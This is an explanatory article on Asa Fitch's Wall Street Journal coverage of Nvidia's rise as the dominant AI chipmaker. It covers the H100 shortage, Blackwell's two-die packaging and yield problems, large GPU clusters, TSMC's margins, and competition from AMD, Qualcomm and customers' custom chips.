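# Asa Fitch's Wall Street Journal coverage of Nvidia's rise as the dominant AI chipmaker

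## Asa Fitch's beat and the surge in demand for Nvidia's chips

Asa Fitch is a journalist at The Wall Street Journal. He covered the semiconductor industry as Nvidia, a Californian designer of graphics chips for video games, became the main supplier of AI processors. Companies that build AI models need those processors in very large numbers, and in 2023 they wanted far more than Nvidia could deliver. Nvidia's market value rose from less than $400 billion at the end of 2022 to nearly $4.7 trillion in February 2026, according to *Jittery stock market's lonely eyes turn to Nvidia earnings* (Choe, 2026). Fitch's articles and podcast appearances covered the demand for the chips, the difficulty of making enough of them, Nvidia's competitors, and the company's growing influence over the rest of the industry.

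### Reporter, then columnist

Fitch spent a decade as a foreign correspondent in the Middle East before he moved to California and began covering the chipmakers Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia. Intel makes the central processors in most PCs, and Qualcomm makes chips for phones. This biography comes from *Here are the WSJ tech journalists whose jobs were eliminated* (Roush, 2025), a list on the trade site Talking Biz News of eleven reporters and editors, including Fitch, whose jobs the Journal cut on 4 March 2025. The list also includes Tom Gryta, an editor who worked on semiconductors.

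Fitch's byline was back in the paper by April. When The Wall Street Journal's *Nvidia’s Move Into Cloud Computing Is Making Things Awkward in Silicon Valley* came out as a podcast on 27 June 2025, the paper described him as a columnist for Heard on the Street, its investment analysis column. It is unclear whether the Journal rehired him or found him the new post before the old one ended.

The change of job matters to anyone who reads Fitch's work in sequence, because a reporter mostly passes on what companies, buyers and analysts say, while a Heard on the Street columnist tells investors how to interpret it. The Wall Street Journal's *What Could Threaten Nvidia's Booming Business?* (2024), another podcast, still described him as a "WSJ reporter" in May 2024. His column of 11 May 2026, *AI's Next Phase Plays Into TSMC's Hands*, excerpted in chipbriefing's *Weekly* (2026), argues that no chip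 company stands to gain more from the current phase of AI than Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, and that the stock doesn't look expensive. Those judgments could prove wrong even if every figure in the column is right.

Several people at the Journal covered Nvidia, so its stories need to be attributed with care. Seetharaman and Dotan (2023) covered the chip shortage in *The AI Boom Runs on Chips, but It Can't Get Enough*, published on 30 May 2023. Dotan lost his job in the same cut as Fitch. Ben Cohen wrote the paper's 2023 profile of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder. According to L'Unione Sarda's *Nvidia, Huang rassegna le dimissioni da ceo effetto immediato da ceo Nvidia* (2026), Huang resigned as chief executive with immediate effect on 12 November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over as interim chief.

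### What the chips do, and who makes and buys them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once. To draw a scene in a video game, a computer has to work out the colour of millions of pixels. The arithmetic is much the same for each pixel, and almost none of it depends on the result for a neighbouring one. A GPU has thousands of small calculating units, so it does this work faster than a central processor, which has a few fast, versatile units.

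Neural networks happen to need the same kind of arithmetic. A large language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding them in bulk. Training sets those numbers. The computer predicts the next word of a passage, measures how far off the prediction was, adjusts all the numbers slightly, and repeats this across a large part of the text on the internet. Inference means using the finished model to answer a request. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular product has to answer requests from all its users throughout the day.

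The largest AI models are trained on thousands of chips because a single chip would take too long. Suppose a training run needs ten million hours of work from one GPU. One chip would take more than 1,100 years, while ten thousand would take about six weeks if they shared the work perfectly, which they never quite do. Real training runs had reached that scale by 2023. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read survey of the market, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that spring, was trained on between 10,000 and 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Smaller projects used fewer chips. The open model Falcon-40B took 384 A100s, and the startup Inflection used about 3,500 H100s for a model comparable to GPT-3.5. A company that only wanted to adapt an existing model needed just dozens of chips or a few hundred.

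According to the same survey, the H100 is about 2.3 times as fast as the A100 in training and 3.5 times as fast in inference. In the example above, the H100 cuts training time from six weeks to eighteen days. That is worth a good deal of money to a startup hoping to release its model before a competitor, and it helps explain why buyers kept queuing for the H100 instead of settling for the A100.

Nvidia designs its GPUs but relies on a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. TSMC was the only foundry that made the H100. Nvidia had used Samsung before, but Samsung apparently could not yet produce chips this advanced to the standard Nvidia needed. Fitch's 2026 column describes TSMC as the go-to manufacturer for just about every kind of chip except memory, including Apple's phone chips. The column also explains that a chip factory costs about the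 same to maintain whether it is busy or half idle, so each extra order adds more to income than to costs. TSMC's gross margin (the share of sales left after the cost of production) rose from roughly 59% to around 66% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, as its factories ran closer to full capacity.

The largest buyers are the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which put GPUs in data centers and rent them out. OpenAI got its computing this way, through Microsoft. Smaller clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda rent out little besides GPUs. Meta and Tesla bought thousands of GPUs for their own use, and so, on a smaller scale, did trading firms like Jane Street and Citadel. Because cloud companies buy chips to rent out, the same demand can be counted twice, once when a startup says it needs 10,000 chips and again when a cloud company orders 10,000 to rent to it.

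### From a slump to an $11 billion forecast

The surge in demand for Nvidia's chips was not yet obvious in the summer of 2022. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 2023 Earnings Hit $8.29B Quarterly Revenue Record* reports that Nvidia's revenue for February to April rose 46% from a year earlier to a record $8.29 billion. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so its fiscal 2023 is mostly calendar 2022.) But in July, Fitch reported that Intel, Nvidia and the memory maker Micron all saw demand weakening in crypto mining, PC gaming and smartphones. The first two were a particular problem for Nvidia because its graphics cards were bought both by gamers and by miners, who ran them around the clock on the calculations that earn cryptocurrency.

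The report is consistent with the accounts. By Choe's figures, Nvidia took in about $27 billion in fiscal 2023. The three quarters after the record first quarter averaged a little over $6 billion each.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In December 2024, Fitch said on The Journal, the paper's daily podcast, that ChatGPT's success had led companies to put money into large models of their own, and that they spent that money on chips that came "almost entirely" from Nvidia.

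The chain took about half a year to reach Nvidia's forecasts. On 24 May 2023 the company reported revenue of $7.19 billion for February to April, still 13% less than a year earlier. ETCentric's *AI Helps Steer Nvidia Toward $1 Trillion Market Capitalization* (2023) puts data center revenue at a record $4.28 billion, up 14% on the year. Revenue from everything else therefore fell by more than a third, from some $4.5 billion to about $2.9 billion. The slump Fitch had reported in July had continued into the spring, and data center growth had not yet made up for it.

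Nvidia then startled people by forecasting sales of $11 billion for May to July. That was 53% more than in the quarter just ended and, as Gordon (2023) noted in *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise*, over 50% more than analysts had expected. Companies that beat expectations usually do so by a few percent, so a gap this large suggests that the analysts had misunderstood the business. Fortune's *The ‘jaw dropping’ guidance heard around the world* (2023), an Associated Press story, put the surprise at $4 billion, and the shares rose by about a quarter. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s stock soars 26% on strong sales forecast amid surging demand* (2023) also reported that profit in the quarter just ended had risen from $1.62 billion to $2.04 billion even though revenue fell.

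(The Journal's own report that evening is probably not safe to credit to Fitch. ETCentric quotes it without naming a writer.)

Data centers were already bringing Nvidia about $3.75 billion a quarter in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the boom Fitch described built on a large existing business. The phrase "almost entirely" is also a little strong, since Google was already training models on processors it had designed itself. But Fitch was right about the order of events and the importance of ChatGPT. With gaming still weak, it's hard to find another reason for Nvidia's May 2023 forecast.

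### The H100 shortage

Nvidia could forecast $11 billion because it had chips on the way. Kress told investors that the company could see demand several quarters ahead and had secured much more supply for the second half of the year, but that supply fell far short of demand. Elon Musk said GPUs were "considerably harder to get than drugs." By August, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, Microsoft's and Google's clouds were effectively sold out for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon's was close to it. An anonymous source said Microsoft employees were queuing for GPU time the way people queued for university mainframes in the 1970s.

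Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the shortage was delaying planned features, including a version of its model that could take in longer documents and one that could handle images. He said the company would be glad if people used its products less. Asked to choose, he preferred more capacity for inference to more for training, though OpenAI was short of both. His preference suggests that demand for chips would last, because a widely used product needs them for as long as people use it, even after the training run ends.

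The H100 was expensive. The simpler version, a card that plugs into an ordinary server, sold for about $30,000 to $32,000. Most buyers wanted servers with eight of the more powerful version, which cost $300,000 to $380,000 per server. Nvidia's own model of that server cost $460,000, including $100,000 for mandatory support.

Supply could not respond quickly to any of this. An H100 took about six months to go from the start of production to being ready for sale (the survey's unconfirmed estimate, from one conversation), and TSMC's big customers reserved factory time perhaps a year or more ahead. A chip that TSMC started the day after the May forecast would have reached a customer in late November. A retired industry professional said the bottleneck was advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Others said it was the memory, which is very hard to manufacture and came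 mostly from the Korean company SK Hynix. Making the silicon itself was not the bottleneck. Nvidia raised prices to some extent, but not enough to bring demand down to supply, and in the end it decided who got the chips.

The survey estimated that customers might want about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion, at a time when Nvidia's whole data-center business had just sold $4.28 billion in a quarter. That total is less reliable than it looks. As the survey notes, it counts some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for the startup that rents from it. The survey also gives 25,000 as a possible figure for Meta, then cites hearsay that the company wanted 100,000 or more. The items add up to 432,000 only with the larger number. With the smaller one, the total drops to 357,000 chips, worth about $12.5 billion. Buyers may also ask for more than they need during a shortage. In August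 2023, a cautious reader could reasonably have concluded that much of this demand would disappear once the chips arrived.

For three years Nvidia regularly beat analysts' forecasts, often by a wide margin. Choe reports that its annual revenue rose from $27 billion in fiscal 2023 to more than $200 billion in fiscal 2026, and that analysts then expected it to add about another $100 billion the following year. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026). That is more than four times its revenue for all of fiscal 2023. Four such quarters would come to over $460 billion, so the forecasts again seem to have been much too low. Data centers brought in about 93% of the total, up from 60% in the spring of 2023. The gaming business, whose weakness Fitch reported in 2022, now hardly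 affects the result.

In May 2023 Huang made the sales pitch that a trillion dollars' worth of the world's data centers would switch from general-purpose processors to chips like his. Three years later Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend a combined $725 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $650 billion they had committed to by February. Much of it was for AI chips, Fitch wrote in his column on TSMC. In the same month Fortune (2026) reported that Wall Street expected Nvidia to take more than a third of the chip industry's sales for the year. Fitch opens his column with the growing strain that big technology companies' demand was putting on the world's capacity to make chips.

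## Limits on supply: making Blackwell chips and linking them in clusters

While customers were still waiting for the H100, Nvidia was preparing Blackwell, a successor that would be much harder to make. The company announced it in March 2024 and planned to ship it in the second half of the year. In early August, *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge* (Wu and King, 2024) reported that engineering problems had delayed two new chips. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal traced the problems to the difficulty of joining two processors and several memory components in one chip (*Nvidia's Future Relies on Chips That Push Technology's Limits*).

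### Why Blackwell is two chips in one

A chip factory projects circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies. The projecting machine covers only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary die. Nvidia had been close to that limit for years. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, a slide presentation by two of the company's engineers (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), gives areas of 8.15, 8.26 and 8.14 square centimetres for the three generations before Blackwell. Those chips still improved because TSMC fitted more transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) into the same space, raising the count from 21 billion to 54 billion to 80 billion.

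TSMC made Blackwell with a variant of the process it used for the H100, so Nvidia couldn't expect another large gain from the process itself. Instead, Nvidia used two dies, each near the maximum size, and joined them so closely that they behave as one GPU. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, and most of the increase comes from doubling the silicon. The link between the two dies carries 10 terabytes of data a second, while the fastest link between separate Blackwell GPUs carries 1.8, a difference that justified the effort of putting both dies in one package. When TechInsights took a Blackwell chip apart for *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), it found the two large dies together with eight stacks of SK Hynix memory.

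Size also affects the share of chips that work. Defects occur more or less at random across a wafer, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−area × defect density), which is the chance that a die has no defects. Using illustrative numbers rather than TSMC's, a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of about 45% for an 8 cm² die and about 20% for a 16 cm² die.

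A factory could cut 800 cm² of silicon into 50 large dies, of which 10 would work, or 100 small ones, of which 45 would work. Joined in pairs, the 45 working small dies would make 22 processors, more than twice as many as the large dies would. The gain comes entirely from testing each die before joining it to another. If the factory paired untested dies, both dies in a pair would have to work, and about 20% of pairs would (45% of 45%), the same share as for the large dies.

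Joining the pieces then loses some of what the testing saved. Blackwell has ten pieces to attach, two processors and eight memory stacks. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, 0.99^10, or about 90%, of the packages work. Small drops in that 99% are expensive:

| Success rate of each joining step | Share of packages that work | Working packages from 22 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 20 |
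| 97% | 74% | 16 |
| 95% | 60% | 13 |

A failed package is a worse loss than a bad die because the working processors and memory inside it are lost too. Gao (2024), in *NVIDIA's "Root Cause of Decline"*, valued a scrapped Blackwell at $40,000. The formula is too pessimistic about the dies, because designers include spare calculating units and switch off the faulty ones, but a bad joint is probably harder to work around.

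### The flaw, the repair and the bill

Earlier Nvidia chips sat on a single thin slab of silicon that carried the wiring between processor and memory. According to Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, that method stops being practical when the slab reaches about three and a half times the maximum die size. Silicon is brittle, and a large, thin slab of it is hard to handle and expensive to make. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use TSMC's replacement, CoWoS-L, which uses an organic base with small silicon bridges embedded where the wiring must be densest.

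With the new base, the package can warp because silicon and the organic material expand by different amounts when they get hot. The bridges between the two processors also have to be placed exactly, or the 10-terabyte link doesn't work. Patel and colleagues reported rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top layers of metal wiring on the die, and called this a primary cause of a delay of several months.

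Nvidia confirmed only part of this. In its *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US securities regulator dated 28 August, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed the Blackwell mask to improve yield. A mask is the stencil for one layer of a chip's circuits. Gao reports that Jensen Huang told analysts the chip needed no functional changes. That would fit the rumor, because a designer can move the wiring in the top layers without touching the transistors underneath.

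Nvidia now expected to begin large-scale production in its fourth fiscal quarter, November to January, and to ship several billion dollars' worth of Blackwell chips in that quarter. Fortune (2024) noted that this was at the late end of the range the company had promised.

The low yield showed up in Nvidia's accounts before Blackwell brought in significant revenue. Gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in one quarter, which Nvidia attributed mainly to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material and a larger share of new products in its data-center sales. On revenue of $30.0 billion, that 3.3-point drop equals about $1 billion. Gao puts the quarter's provisions at $908 million, which would explain nearly all of the drop, but chipmakers write off some stock in most quarters, so Blackwell may not account for the whole sum. Nvidia could easily afford the provisions, having earned $16.6 billion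 after tax that quarter, and its gross margin was still five points higher than a year earlier.

On 23 October (Shibu, 2024, *‘100% Nvidia’s Fault’*), Huang said the chip had worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low. "It was 100% NVIDIA's fault," he said (HotHardware, *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*). He added that a Blackwell computer needed seven newly designed types of chip, all going into production at once, and that TSMC had helped Nvidia recover. He dismissed reports of tension between the two companies as "fake news."

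Huang had a reason to be generous, since Nvidia had no other foundry that could make the chip. But his account fits the mask change, because the masks follow Nvidia's design. He did not say whether the flaw was in the joints between the dies. The Journal's explanation is plausible and the rumors support it, but Nvidia has not confirmed it.

Even with a perfect design, Nvidia would have been short of chips because TSMC lacked enough CoWoS-L packaging capacity. Patel and colleagues describe a plan to reach more than a million chips a quarter while TSMC was building one new packaging plant and converting lines in another. They expected Nvidia to fill the gap partly with H100-generation chips and partly with a simpler Blackwell that had one die and four memory stacks. The simpler chip could use the older packaging, which companies such as Amkor and Samsung could provide. For the full two-die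 chip, Nvidia depended on TSMC for both the silicon and the packaging.

Nvidia may not be able to take this approach much further. Andrew Feldman, the founder of Cerebras, told reporters that joining two dies is hard, four harder and eight harder still. Feldman is not neutral, since Cerebras competes with Nvidia by making a single enormous chip. But Tom's Hardware reports, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia has dropped a four-die design for Rubin Ultra, a chip due in 2027, over doubts about manufacturing it. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cites a similar report in a Taiwanese newspaper. The rumored version had four processors and sixteen memory stacks. If each of these twenty pieces had a 99% chance of being attached successfully, only about 82% of packages would work.

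### Clusters of 100,000 GPUs

By November 2024, the largest buyers were competing to connect the most Nvidia chips in one place. Fitch (2024) reported in *AI's future and Nvidia's fortunes ride on the race* that Elon Musk's xAI had built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100-generation GPUs in Memphis, in a matter of months. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was training its models on a cluster bigger than any he had seen reported elsewhere. A year earlier, people in the industry had considered a cluster of tens of thousands of chips very large.

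The rest of the article is available in summaries. IEEE ComSoc's *Superclusters of Nvidia GPU/AI chips combined with end-to-end network platforms* adds that OpenAI and Microsoft were building big new sites together and that Google was building its own. Musk planned to double Colossus to 200,000 chips and then build a cluster of 300,000 newer ones. At an estimated $30,000 per chip, 100,000 Blackwells would cost $3 billion, excluding power and other equipment.

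The chips have to be close together because they exchange results throughout training. Each GPU processes its share of the data and works out how the model's numbers should change. The GPUs then combine their results before any of them can start the next step. They do this many thousands of times, so a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle. Inside a Blackwell rack, 72 GPUs are connected at 1.8 terabytes a second each. Between racks, each GPU gets about a ninth of that, according to the specifications Patel and colleagues give.

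Nvidia (2024) credited its own Ethernet equipment with making a network the size of Colossus possible. According to Tirumala and Wong, the equipment raised the share of the network's theoretical capacity in use from 60% to 95%, but that is a supplier's figure for its own product. The equipment sells well. Nvidia reported networking revenue of $3.67 billion for May to July 2024 alone, so the $3.13 billion that IEEE ComSoc and TechSpot both give for all of 2024 can't be right.

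Large clusters are also hard to power and cool. SemiAnalysis estimated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs more than 150 megawatts of data center capacity. Most data centers can supply and cool 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack, according to Patel and colleagues, while a rack of 72 Blackwells uses about 125. Fans can't remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators pipe liquid directly to the chips. Early versions of the system had leaks.

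Larger clusters fail more often, even if each chip is just as reliable. IEEE ComSoc notes that chips and other parts failed routinely when Meta trained a version of its Llama model for 54 days on more than 16,000 GPUs. Meta's 2024 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. That averages to about one interruption per GPU every six years, including those caused by surrounding equipment.

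A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the same failure rate per chip would stop about every half hour. If it took ten minutes to replace the faulty part with a spare, reload the last saved copy of the model and redo the lost work, Meta's cluster would lose about 5% of its time and the larger one about a third. Operators therefore need faster recovery and spares as well as better chips. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia recommends holding at least one of the 18 trays of processors in each rack in reserve. In a cluster of 100,000 Blackwells, that would leave more than 5,500 GPUs, worth about $167 million, idle until others fail.

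The more important doubt was whether bigger clusters would produce better models. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Journal that adding chips had worked extremely well from dozens up to 100,000, but that there was no evidence it would work with a million chips and a $100 billion system. Huang was much more confident. According to Slashdot's *AI's Future and Nvidia's Fortunes Ride on the Race* (2024), he said the next generation of clusters "starts at around 100,000 Blackwells." He also said that millions of GPUs would certainly be needed eventually.

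Huang's company sells the GPUs, and past results with 100,000 chips couldn't show what would happen with a million. But Nvidia's sales didn't depend only on the answer, because developers use GPUs for a model's main training run, for refining the model afterward, and for answering users' requests. Huang told investors that demand was growing for all three.

Buyers kept building larger clusters. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At 125 kilowatts per rack of 72 Blackwells, that is enough for roughly 545,000 chips, more than five times the number of GPUs in the original Colossus. AI models have also improved very quickly since Fitch's article, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from larger clusters, because training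 methods also improved.

### Full factories at TSMC

All these clusters depend on TSMC's output. In the summer of 2024, Nvidia had committed $27.8 billion to components and manufacturing capacity, according to its filing. That was nearly four times what it had spent in the latest quarter to make everything it sold. That November, Colette Kress still expected demand for Blackwell to exceed supply for several quarters.

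Fitch's May 2026 column, *AI's Next Phase Plays Into TSMC's Hands*, covers the same shortage from the manufacturer's side. In the long excerpt in Climateer Investing's *Chips* (2026), Fitch writes that investors had lately preferred memory makers, whose prices had soared, and Intel and AMD, whose central processors do more of the work when AI runs as autonomous agents. He argues that TSMC gains whichever processor is popular, because it makes nearly all of them.

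The column's main evidence is the rise in TSMC's gross margin from 59% to 66%. Fuller production can cause such a rise without any change in price. For example, a hypothetical factory can make 10,000 wafers a month, sells them for $10,000 each, and spends $600 on materials for each one. Its buildings and machines cost $28 million a month whether it uses them or not. At 8,000 wafers, revenue is $80 million and costs are $32.8 million, a margin of 59%. At 10,000 wafers, revenue is $100 million and costs are $34 million, a margin of 66%. The last 2,000 wafers add $20 million to revenue but only $1.2 million to costs.

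Full factories explain only part of TSMC's actual margin. On the company's earnings call, according to VectorShift, chief financial officer Wendell Huang listed cost cutting and a favorable exchange rate alongside high utilization. (TSMC charges mostly in US dollars and pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars.) MacroMicro adds that TSMC had raised prices on its advanced chips earlier in the year. Those price rises are also a sign of the shortage, since a company can usually raise prices only when customers have nowhere else to buy.

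Fitch also reported Wendell Huang's warning that TSMC's margins would shrink later in 2026 as it began high-volume production of N2, its newest generation of chips. New production lines cost more until they run smoothly. The warning was correct, but the effect was small. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in the third-quarter margin to these chips. Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, puts the margin at 66.4%, down 1.3 points from the previous quarter but still slightly above the level in Fitch's column. TSMC expected about 66% for the fourth quarter.

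TSMC planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and had nearly 20 plants under construction, according to Zheng. That investment is less than a tenth of the $725 billion that the four big buyers planned to spend, though their total also covers land, buildings and power. TSMC has a reason to be cautious about expanding, because high margins depend on keeping factories full. If orders for the invented factory fell to 5,000 wafers, its margin would drop to 38% because it would still have to pay for the machines.

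Customers have few alternatives to TSMC. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost every AI company works with it, which means many of Nvidia's competitors need the same factories. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chipmaking project, TeraFab, but they are negotiating with TSMC about it, and Wei insists that TSMC run any joint plant. Most of TSMC's planned factories are in Taiwan, so the expansion will do little to spread the risk of an earthquake or a conflict there. Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large. TSMC was adding capacity while its customers kept raising their orders, and he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

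## Rivals, customers' own chips and Jensen Huang's strategy

Many of Nvidia's competitors need the same TSMC factories, so none of them can take business from it very quickly. But in May 2024 The Wall Street Journal published a report on what could slow Nvidia down: competing chipmakers, chips that Nvidia's largest customers were designing for themselves, AI startups' poor returns on their spending, and changes in AI that might favor other hardware. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had recently more than tripled to $26 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia shares jump 4% as the AI boom fuels another blockbuster quarter* (2024).

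Fitch discussed the challenges facing Nvidia that week on The Wall Street Journal's Tech News Briefing podcast. He may well have written the report too, but that isn't clear from the podcast notes.

### Rival chipmakers and CUDA

Nvidia's high prices leave room for competitors. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip that costs $7,500 to make sells for $30,000. A rival with the same costs could charge half as much and still earn a 50% margin. In 2024 the closest rival was AMD, which also makes GPUs.

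Rivals could also compete on power use. An analyst named Bryson told Fortune (2024) that a product needing considerably less power could win substantial business, because GPU data centers were using more and more electricity. If a site can draw only 100 megawatts, its owner may pay extra for a chip that does more work per watt.

Stacy Rasgon, who follows chip companies for the research firm Bernstein, thought Nvidia was defending its position well. Much of that defense is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. CUDA includes routines for common jobs, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, and Nvidia's engineers have tuned these routines for each generation of chips. A company that switches to AMD has to replace them, check that its models still give the same results, and then recover any lost speed.

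The cost of switching depends mostly on how much code a company has to move, while the savings grow with the number of chips it buys. If four engineers, at $500,000 each, need a year to move the code, the switch costs $2 million. A startup that would save $2 million on chips gains nothing from the move, but a company that would save $2 billion can easily afford it.

CUDA also had a long head start. It was about 20 years old by the time of Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. Huang argued in 2024 that a wide base of developers makes the platform more valuable (Hetzner, 2024, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang plays down competition worries as key supplier disappoints*). Cloud companies buy chips that their customers already know how to program, and programmers learn the system they can rent anywhere.

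However, most AI developers no longer write much CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework that translates it into instructions for the chip. The Primer Desk, an unsigned explainer, argues that this layer determines whether customers are locked in to Nvidia. PyTorch now supports AMD's chips by default, so users don't have to find a special version or maintain their own fixes. That helps most with standard models, because developers who have written their own CUDA routines for extra speed still have to rewrite them.

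AMD's recent orders suggest that CUDA doesn't stop the very largest buyers from choosing other chips. In October 2025 AMD announced that OpenAI would install 6 gigawatts of its GPUs over several years, more than six times the capacity of Colossus 2. Meta placed an order of the same size in February 2026. To win OpenAI's order, AMD also gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if the project met certain targets. Nvidia helps fund buyers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave, according to Tully's *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks*. Neither company's orders, then, reliably show which chips customers prefer.

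In June 2026, Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the phone-chip company Qualcomm, presented a five-year plan for data centers that Fortune (2026) described as a challenge to Nvidia's dominance. "It's never too late for Qualcomm," he told analysts, and the shares rose by as much as 15% that day. Qualcomm also addressed the CUDA problem directly. Nusca (2026), in *Fortune Tech*, noted that it had struck a deal with Modular, a startup whose software lets the same AI program run on different makers' chips.

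On a Journal podcast that month, Fitch called Nvidia the "elephant in the room" for a challenger, apparently Qualcomm. Qualcomm's sales targets support that description, because the company could meet them with little effect on Nvidia. It wants $5 billion of data center revenue in fiscal 2027 and $15 billion by fiscal 2029, according to Market Signal's *Bloomberg Tech* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg broadcast. Nvidia's data centers brought in about $108 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. At that rate, Nvidia would match Qualcomm's 2027 target in about four days and its 2029 target in about 13.

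### Customers that design their own chips

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google accounted for about 40% of Nvidia's sales in the spring of 2024, Fortune reported. That was more than $10 billion in a quarter. All four were also designing AI chips, and Google had used its own, called TPUs, since 2015.

A custom chip costs a lot to design, but after that the company pays only for manufacturing and any outside design help, and avoids Nvidia's margin. In a hypothetical case, the design costs $500 million, and each chip costs $12,000 to make and replaces a $30,000 GPU. The company saves $18,000 a chip and recovers the design cost after about 28,000 chips. If it takes two custom chips to replace one GPU, the saving falls to $6,000 per GPU and the company has to replace about 83,000 GPUs to break even, or more if the custom chips use extra electricity. The largest buyers try this and most startups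 don't because it takes such large volumes to recover the design cost.

A cloud company can most easily use its own chips for its own products, because its engineers control the software. But customers who rent computing may already have code that runs on Nvidia's GPUs. In 2024, this was a good reason to expect custom chips to take only part of the market.

Google, an Nvidia customer, has since also become a competing supplier of chips. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Google followed with a new chip for inference in April 2026, according to the Journal's podcast list on Audioboom.

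Other buyers are also turning to custom chips. OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom have developed an inference chip called Jalapeño, as Nusca reported in June 2026. *Qualcomm's Data Center Debut, OpenAI's Jalapeño, and the Memory-as-Strategic Infrastructure Debate* (2026), an episode of The Six Five Pod, lists Microsoft's Maia 300 chip and a $120 billion custom-chip deal between Google and the chip designer Marvell among its topics. In October 2026 Qualcomm's finance chief described a ten-year, $60 billion agreement with Amazon for custom chips and optical connections, according to CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Akash Palkhiwala*.

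The totals are large, but they cover long periods. Amazon's agreement averages $6 billion a year, or about five days of Nvidia's data center sales. If Google spread its $120 billion over five years, each year's spending would equal about 20 days of those sales. But the prices in these deals don't include Nvidia's margin, so a dollar spent on custom chips probably buys more computing than a dollar spent on Nvidia's.

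Use of custom chips and Nvidia's sales could both grow because buyers wanted more chips than manufacturers could make. In a shortage, Google can install every TPU it gets and still buy all the GPUs Nvidia will sell it. Once supply catches up, a buyer with enough computing power will probably cut orders for the more expensive chip first, unless its customers insist on Nvidia.

### Whether AI can pay for the chips

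The Journal reported that startups had earned back only a fraction of some $50 billion spent on Nvidia's chips. The figure matches a March 2024 estimate by the venture capital firm Sequoia, which compared $50 billion of spending on Nvidia chips in 2023 with $3 billion of revenue. Nvidia could lose these orders even without a competitor, because startups buy or rent chips with investors' money, and investors will stop paying if the revenue doesn't come.

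The comparison made the startups' finances look somewhat worse than they were, because a chip bought in 2023 can earn money for several years. But it also left out the electricity, staff and buildings they had to pay for out of the same $3 billion.

Market Signal reports that a June 2026 analysis put AI revenue at $170 billion a year, growing about 200% annually. That is only about 40% of what Nvidia's data center business would take in over a year at its November pace, compared with 6% using the 2023 figures, though the two ratios aren't strictly comparable because the newer revenue figure may count more companies. The danger has receded but remains, and it would grow if revenue growth slowed while buyers were still paying for chips they had ordered when revenue was rising faster.

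More efficient AI could also reduce the need for chips. If programmers can get the same answer with a fifth of the computing, a customer could in principle buy a fifth of the GPUs. But Jared Quincy Davis, whose startup rents out AI computing, argued in the Journal's report that greater efficiency makes the market larger, because people find more uses for something when it gets cheaper.

He is right only if use grows faster than the cost per task falls. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a month at 10 cents each, for a total of $100,000. If the cost drops to 2 cents, the company's bill rises only if it runs more than five million tasks a month. At three million, the bill falls to $60,000, and at ten million it rises to $200,000.

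Which of these happens depends on the job. A law firm that uses AI to summarize its 5,000 contracts won't acquire more contracts just because the summaries get cheaper, but a programmer may well have an AI agent try ten solutions instead of one. Nvidia benefits only if the extra work runs on its GPUs, which doesn't follow from Davis's argument.

Investors feared the worse outcome in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had taken relatively little computing to train. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value. The investors who sold were wrong about the next two years. Orders continued, and Nvidia's data center sales are now almost five times what they were when the Journal published its report. That is what Davis predicted, but the growth doesn't prove Davis's reasoning, because developers were also spending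 more on training and investors were giving them more to spend.

### Inference and the Groq deal

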